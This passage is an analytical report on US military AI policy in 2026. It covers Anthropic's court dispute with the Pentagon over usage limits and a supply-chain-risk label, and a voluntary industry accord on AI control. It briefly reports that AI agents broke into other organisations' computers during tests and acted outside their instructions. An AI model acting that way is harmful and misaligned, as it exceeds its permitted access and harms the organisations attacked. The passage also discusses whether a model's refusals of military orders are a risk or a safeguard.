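The reply has some merit where an AI system works better than what soldiers already have, because people would die while the military waited for a perfect one. But a rival's recklessness does not make a faulty system useful. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Khlaaf and Myers West add that an enemy can exploit an AI model's weaknesses. If Chinese forces adopted an unreliable targeting system, the sensible response might be to learn how to fool it.

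### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over who may limit the military use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following timeline, based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and the company refused.

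On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk. The government had historically kept that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The government formalized the label on 3 March under two laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed.

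In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The evidence included an internal Pentagon memo that raised Anthropic's risk level because the company had talked to the press. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

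The threat in this case was an American supplier, Anthropic, which the Pentagon feared might alter Claude to refuse something the military considered necessary. The evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The government worried that people could die if a model refused during a battle.

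That evidence was fairly thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But the court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and deferred to the Pentagon on national security, so the ruling does not establish that Anthropic would have sabotaged anything.

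The Pentagon has a good argument that Americans elect a president and Congress, not Amodei, to decide how their armed forces fight. A company that can veto cruel operations could also veto ones that are bad for its business. The weakness of "any lawful use" is that the law does not yet address some of what AI makes possible. American agencies can buy people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into files on millions of citizens. Much of this might be lawful until Congress forbids it, and the officials who want to do it are often the first to interpret the law.

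Anthropic's limits partly substituted for rules that Congress had not written. But the company could change them at any time, as it changed its pledge to pause, and they could not bind the military once it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the February ban, saying it included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

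The ruling could also raise the risk of a coup. AI that refuses illegal orders would be a safeguard, but the court accepted the possibility that a model would refuse orders as a reason to remove its supplier. If other companies conclude that the models they sell to the government should never refuse, a president attempting a coup would face one fewer obstacle. Congress could prevent this by deciding which orders a military AI must reject and who may inspect its training.

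On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Outside supporters of both sides then made security arguments. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former officials said that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A think tank close to Trump supported the Pentagon and pointed to Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

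The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. By late November the court had not announced a decision. On 20 November Emil Michael still called Anthropic a risk, and complained that it forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two in the court's account. Freedom Bunker reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, so the company's terms evidently allowed a good deal of military work.

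### An accord, a task force and no brakes

While this case was in court, the government had to respond to AI systems that had misbehaved without China's involvement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and in September Amodei called for a slower pace. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. He also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

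Three days after the remark about brakes, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

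The accord covers the behaviour of the AI itself. The companies undertook to keep their tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. When officials met them again on 3 December, they agreed that the controls would "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Eighteen months earlier, the American centre's list of tasks did not include loss of control. By the time of the accord, agents had been shown acting outside their instructions, and the public was worried. Those are more likely causes of the accord than any argument about China, and the race did not prevent it. Trump's determination to stay ahead may explain why the accord is voluntary, although he has resisted regulation in many industries where China is not the issue.

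STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that on the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term also covers ordinary AI, so an official who promises American leadership in Super Intelligence may not mean AI that is far more capable than people.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", so the threat it is meant to counter is a rival. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Michael. None of the four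 runs the centre that tests AI models. But the force must also study the risks of AI and review how companies report hacks and other incidents, so its work is not only about China.

A related Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, has a narrower view of the danger. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the task force's concern with foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. These categories would not include an AI agent that attacked a company on its own initiative.

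Under the dates agreed in December, the companies must hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. Clayton's force must report within 120 days of its creation, or by around 1 February. It could recommend making the accord law. Until then, if an auditor finds that a company cannot control its best model, the company's own directors will decide whether to stop using it.
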